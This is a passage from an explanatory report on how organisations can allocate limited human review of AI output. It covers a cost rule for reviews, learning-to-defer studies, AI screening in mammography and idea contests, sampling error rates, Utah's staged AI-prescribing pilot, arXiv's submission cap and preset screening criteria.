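| A model passes on the cases people handle better | Human work on cases the model handles well | People get an odd mix of cases and judge them worse |
| AI screens or ranks the candidates | Reading of weak candidates | Good candidates vanish unseen |
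| People check a random sample | Almost all the checking | Rare errors don't appear in the sample |
| People check less as the system builds a record | Most of the later checking | A clean record may reflect luck or careless review |
| Someone limits how much arrives | Reading of any kind | The limit holds back good work too |
| People set criteria in advance | Decisions about single cases | The criteria miss something a person would have noticed |

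### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the first design. Review an item if

chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

Suppose an AI system writes instructions for the laboratory's robotic bench, and each set has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would waste $50,000. A review costs $200 and catches 60% of such mistakes. It saves $600 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.2%, the review saves only $60 and the laboratory should skip it. The review breaks even when the chance of a mistake is about 0.67%.

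The rule also shows how good the reviewer has to be. If the chance of error is 2%, a review saves more than it costs only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of mistakes. A reviewer who approves almost everything and catches only 10% of them saves the laboratory $100 for every $200 it spends on reviews.

Reviewers can also reject correct work. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct instructions, and each rejection causes a delay that costs $5,000, false alarms cost an average of $245 per review. The net saving of $355 still exceeds $200. If they wrongly reject 10%, the net saving falls to $110, which is too little to justify the review.

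An average error rate can hide large differences between items. Suppose 1,000 sets of instructions have an average error rate of 0.2%, but a warning signal picks out 50 with a rate of 3%. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $200,000 and save $60,000, while reviewing only the 50 would cost $10,000 and save $45,000. A good warning signal therefore makes review profitable, although the 950 unreviewed sets would still contain about half an error on average.

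When working hours are fixed, time spent on one review is unavailable for other work, so reviews should be ranked by how much they save per hour. A review that saves $300 in 15 minutes should come before one that saves $600 in an hour.

For the hypotheses themselves, the rule gives different results before and after screening. Suppose a 20-minute reading costs $30, a wasted test costs $50,000 and the reader catches 60% of fatal flaws. Reading the AI system's final pick is then worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above 0.1%. Suppose also that a rejected hypothesis has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth rescuing, a rescue is worth $20,000 and the reader would recognise 60% of such hypotheses. Reading a rejected hypothesis is worth $12, less than the $30 it costs.

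### Passing on the cases that people handle better

In learning to defer, engineers train a model to decide which cases to answer itself and which to pass to a person. The person then decides the case instead of checking the model's answer. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the model should ideally pass a case on when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. The model should therefore keep a hard case if the person is more likely to get it wrong than the model is.

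In the earlier example of 100 pairs of hypotheses, the AI system picks the better one 75 times and the laboratory's head 60 times. Twenty of those pairs might concern a bacterium the head has studied for years, with the head getting 14 of them right and the AI system 11. If the system leaves those 20 to the head and decides the other 80, of which it gets 64 right, together they get 78 right, which counts as synergy.

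To learn this division, the model needs many past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer. A hospital may have such cases for X-rays, but the laboratory has few for hypotheses.

Most methods also assume that a person is equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' own system learns how a person's accuracy usually varies over a session and, where possible, takes account of whether the person's latest answers were right.

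They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Tracking these changes raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain was largest for the annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

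Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, since the system lost at most 0.36 points without any feedback on recent answers. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert departed from the pattern. These results show the method can work, but the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, whereas a tired radiologist may do worst on the hardest images. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the accuracy records to monitor workers. They also warn that the model takes over more cases when it rates the person as unreliable, which reduces oversight if the model is wrong.

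A deferral system can make people less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were.

The reverse happens in searches for rare targets, where people miss the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more often wrong. Nobody told them what mix to expect or whether their answers were right, so a warning might help. Even so, an organisation should measure people's accuracy on the cases the system passes on, because their accuracy on an ordinary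 mix may be a poor guide.

Referring a case to a reviewer also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its rule that a system should refer a case only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the delay. In the bench example, a review saves $600 and costs $200. If it also delays ten other items at a cost of $50 each, the total cost is $700 and the laboratory should skip the review. A busy reviewer should therefore get fewer and riskier cases.

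In this model the experts are always right, which makes human review look better than it is. But real systems share one of the model's problems, which is that the system learns whether an answer was right only when it passes the case to an expert. If lucky early results make it overestimate its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops passing those cases on and never corrects the estimate. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having the system assume the worst until it has enough expert answers.

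The same study found that a model's confidence can be a poor warning signal. A small open model answered each question 20 times, and confidence was measured by how often its answers agreed. On two sets of mathematics questions, accuracy generally rose with agreement. On medical questions, accuracy barely changed until all 20 answers matched, and even then the model was right only 79% of the time. A hospital that reviewed only the cases where the model's answers differed would have missed errors in about a fifth of the unanimous cases.

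### Letting AI read first

An AI screen can be quite inaccurate and still improve the laboratory's choice, as long as the head then judges the shortlist independently. Evidence from a large screening operation suggests that some of the benefit doesn't need a language model.

Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, used data from a platform that collects advertising and product ideas for large companies. Its experts had rated 74,436 ideas in 153 contests. The researchers combined these ratings with language models' ratings to train a statistical model that predicts which ideas the sponsoring companies chose. De Freitas and colleagues report that, with this model, the platform could have found every finalist while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if it had sorted them by the experts' average score.

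Most of the reduction came from giving some experts' ratings more weight than others'. Yang and colleagues attribute 3.8% to the language models. This could mean 3.8% of the reduction or 3.8 of the 28.4 percentage points, but either would be a small part of the total.

Reweighting can help this much because a simple average gives good and bad judges equal weight. Suppose two people read the laboratory's hypotheses with independent errors, one with a selection accuracy of 0.7 and the other with 0.3. The average of their scores has an accuracy of 0.64, which is worse than the better reader alone. Giving the better reader about four times the weight raises it to 0.72. This requires no extra reading, but the laboratory needs past results to identify the better reader.

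The language models may affect staffing more than the number of reviews. With them, the platform could have done without 5 of its 10 experts, compared with 3 with only the statistical model. The experts the language models could imitate best were not necessarily the worst, so a platform that dropped them might lose good judges.

The study measures success by what sponsors chose, so it doesn't show whether the chosen ideas sold. It also used past contests, whose finalists were already known. In a new contest, the platform would have to decide when to stop reading without knowing whether it had found all the finalists. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training such systems on sales or other later results when available. For untried ideas, they suggest having AI write the strongest case for each before people score it.

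Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence because doctors eventually learn who had cancer. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed, was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports using AI to allocate human attention more than it supports letting AI reject cases alone.

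The saving in such programmes depends on the chosen cut-off. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, therefore decline to calculate an average saving across studies. They describe a British programme in which 48.3% of women would have been called back for further tests at the manufacturer's preset threshold. Local adjustment reduced the figure to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

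### Checking a sample

Random checks are the least time-consuming way to find out how often a system goes wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues relied on them in their 2026 meta-analysis of people working with AI. AI agents screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, kept 2,403, and included 420 papers after reviewing the full texts. The researchers checked 30 papers each for screening, full-text review and data extraction.

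The researchers don't report how many errors they found. Suppose they found none at one of the stages. If 10% of the agents' decisions were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, an error-free sample of 30 therefore rules out only error rates above about 10%. In general, an error-free sample of n rules out rates above roughly 3/n, so they would need about 300 checks without an error to rule out rates above 1%.

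When most decisions are rejections, even a 1% error rate among them can exclude a large share of the eligible studies. The agents rejected 13,092 records at the first stage. If 1% of those were eligible, the analysis would be missing about 131 studies, nearly a quarter of all that belonged in it. Yet a random sample of 30 rejections would contain no errors 74% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had a model from another company audit 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements arose because it couldn't open the papers. It found no incorrect numbers in the extracted data. An AI auditor can check far more than 30 papers, but its agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

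Thirty random checks are still useful for detecting a system that works badly. If 30% of its decisions were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one error. Random checks are much less useful for finding a few good hypotheses among those rejected. Suppose five of the 950 that the laboratory's AI system rejects are worth testing. Reading 30 at random would take 600 of the staff's 1,000 minutes and have only about a 15% chance of finding any of the five. The staff would probably find more by reading hypotheses that only just missed the shortlist, but they couldn't use that sample to estimate the overall error rate.

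### Loosening control in stages

An organisation can review everything at first, then review less as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, the US state of Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

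The second stage removes the requirement that a doctor approve each prescription first, so a patient may already be using the treatment when the doctor looks at the case. By Baum and Laux's definitions, no human is then in or on the loop for that prescription, unless the doctor can still stop the treatment in time.

The first stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no harm among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. Careless review also makes a clean record less informative. If doctors catch every error, finding none in 100 prescriptions rules out error rates above about 3%. If they catch only 60% of errors, it rules out only rates above about 5%.

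Utah limits the harm from undetected errors by restricting the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Under the review rule, this lower potential harm makes less review reasonable. The case for moving on to sampling would be much weaker if the system could prescribe blood thinners, for example. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and relaxes specific rules without endorsing the product. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws the agreement leaves in place.

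Staged autonomy suits decisions that are frequent, similar and quick to show results. The laboratory tests one hypothesis every 60 working days, so its AI system would need more than 20 years to reach its hundredth test. The laboratory could build a track record for the system sooner on smaller tasks, such as discarding duplicate hypotheses or ordering supplies.

### Limiting what arrives

All these designs leave the number of items unchanged, but an organisation can also accept fewer. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls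 this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

A cap on submissions makes authors do some of the screening, because they have to choose their two most important papers. Authors know their own work better than a moderator does. But the cap limits a researcher with five good papers as much as one with five poor ones, and rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy restricts the science entering the record to what moderators have time for, even though AI lets researchers get from a question to a result in days.

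Submissions did not fall under the author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at about 42,000, roughly 4% above September's. October has an extra day, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the cap, but any effect was too small to reduce the moderators' load.

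One reason may be that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by having different members submit. The limit also does not prevent growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

The laboratory can enforce a limit more easily, because it can tell its AI system to send only 50 hypotheses. But the limit doesn't determine which 50. If the system stops after writing 50, the laboratory gives up the advantage of a large pool. The system could instead write 1,000 and send the best 50, but that is a form of screening and has all the same risks.

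### Setting criteria in advance

People can also spend their time setting rules for choosing and let AI apply them. The laboratory's staff might require that a hypothesis be testable within 60 days and below a certain cost, forbid experiments with especially dangerous strains, and state how much more they value a radical success than a safe one. If they spend ten hours on these criteria and the system applies them to 1,000 hypotheses, they have spent 36 seconds per hypothesis.

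This arrangement applies people's aims consistently. It can also set limits whose need wouldn't be apparent from any single choice, such as a maximum share of tests for any one theory. The order of the criteria can matter too. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which judging novelty before feasibility produced a lower average level of innovation but a wider range than judging feasibility first. A laboratory that wants one exceptional hypothesis might therefore consider novelty first.

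The criteria may miss what a person would have noticed in a particular case. For their review of mammography studies, Ciurescu and colleagues wrote fixed rules that a computer applied to the titles and abstracts of 1,743 records. The rules found only 18 of the 24 eligible studies in that set. Citation searches had already recovered three of the missing six. The researchers found the other three only after a reviewer's criticism led them to check the screening, and two of those were among the more consequential studies in the review.

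The check suggests a way to reduce such losses. The researchers wrote a second set of rules that relied mainly on subject headings and keywords instead of the wording of the abstracts. The two sets disagreed on 250 records, which the researchers examined, reading 20 in full. The laboratory could do the same by having two people write criteria separately and reading only the hypotheses on which the two sets disagree. Hypotheses that both sets reject would still go unread.

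Criteria can also go out of date. The upgrade to the British mammography machines changed what a given AI score meant, but the threshold stayed the same. Ciurescu and colleagues recommend monitoring the distribution of scores, because a shift can appear within weeks, long before anyone knows which women have cancer. The laboratory could likewise watch for a sudden change in how many hypotheses meet its criteria.

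Some failures don't show up in the scores. Suppose the criteria reject any hypothesis that contradicts a well-supported result, and hypothesis 87 contradicts one. A technician may remember that the experiments behind that result used a contaminated strain. The technician would object on reading hypothesis 87, but probably wouldn't think to mention the strain while the staff were writing general criteria. In two of their 17 hours, the staff could read six rejected hypotheses from each batch. They would rarely come across number 87, but they might notice that the system was rejecting several good ideas for the same bad reason, and they could then change the rule.
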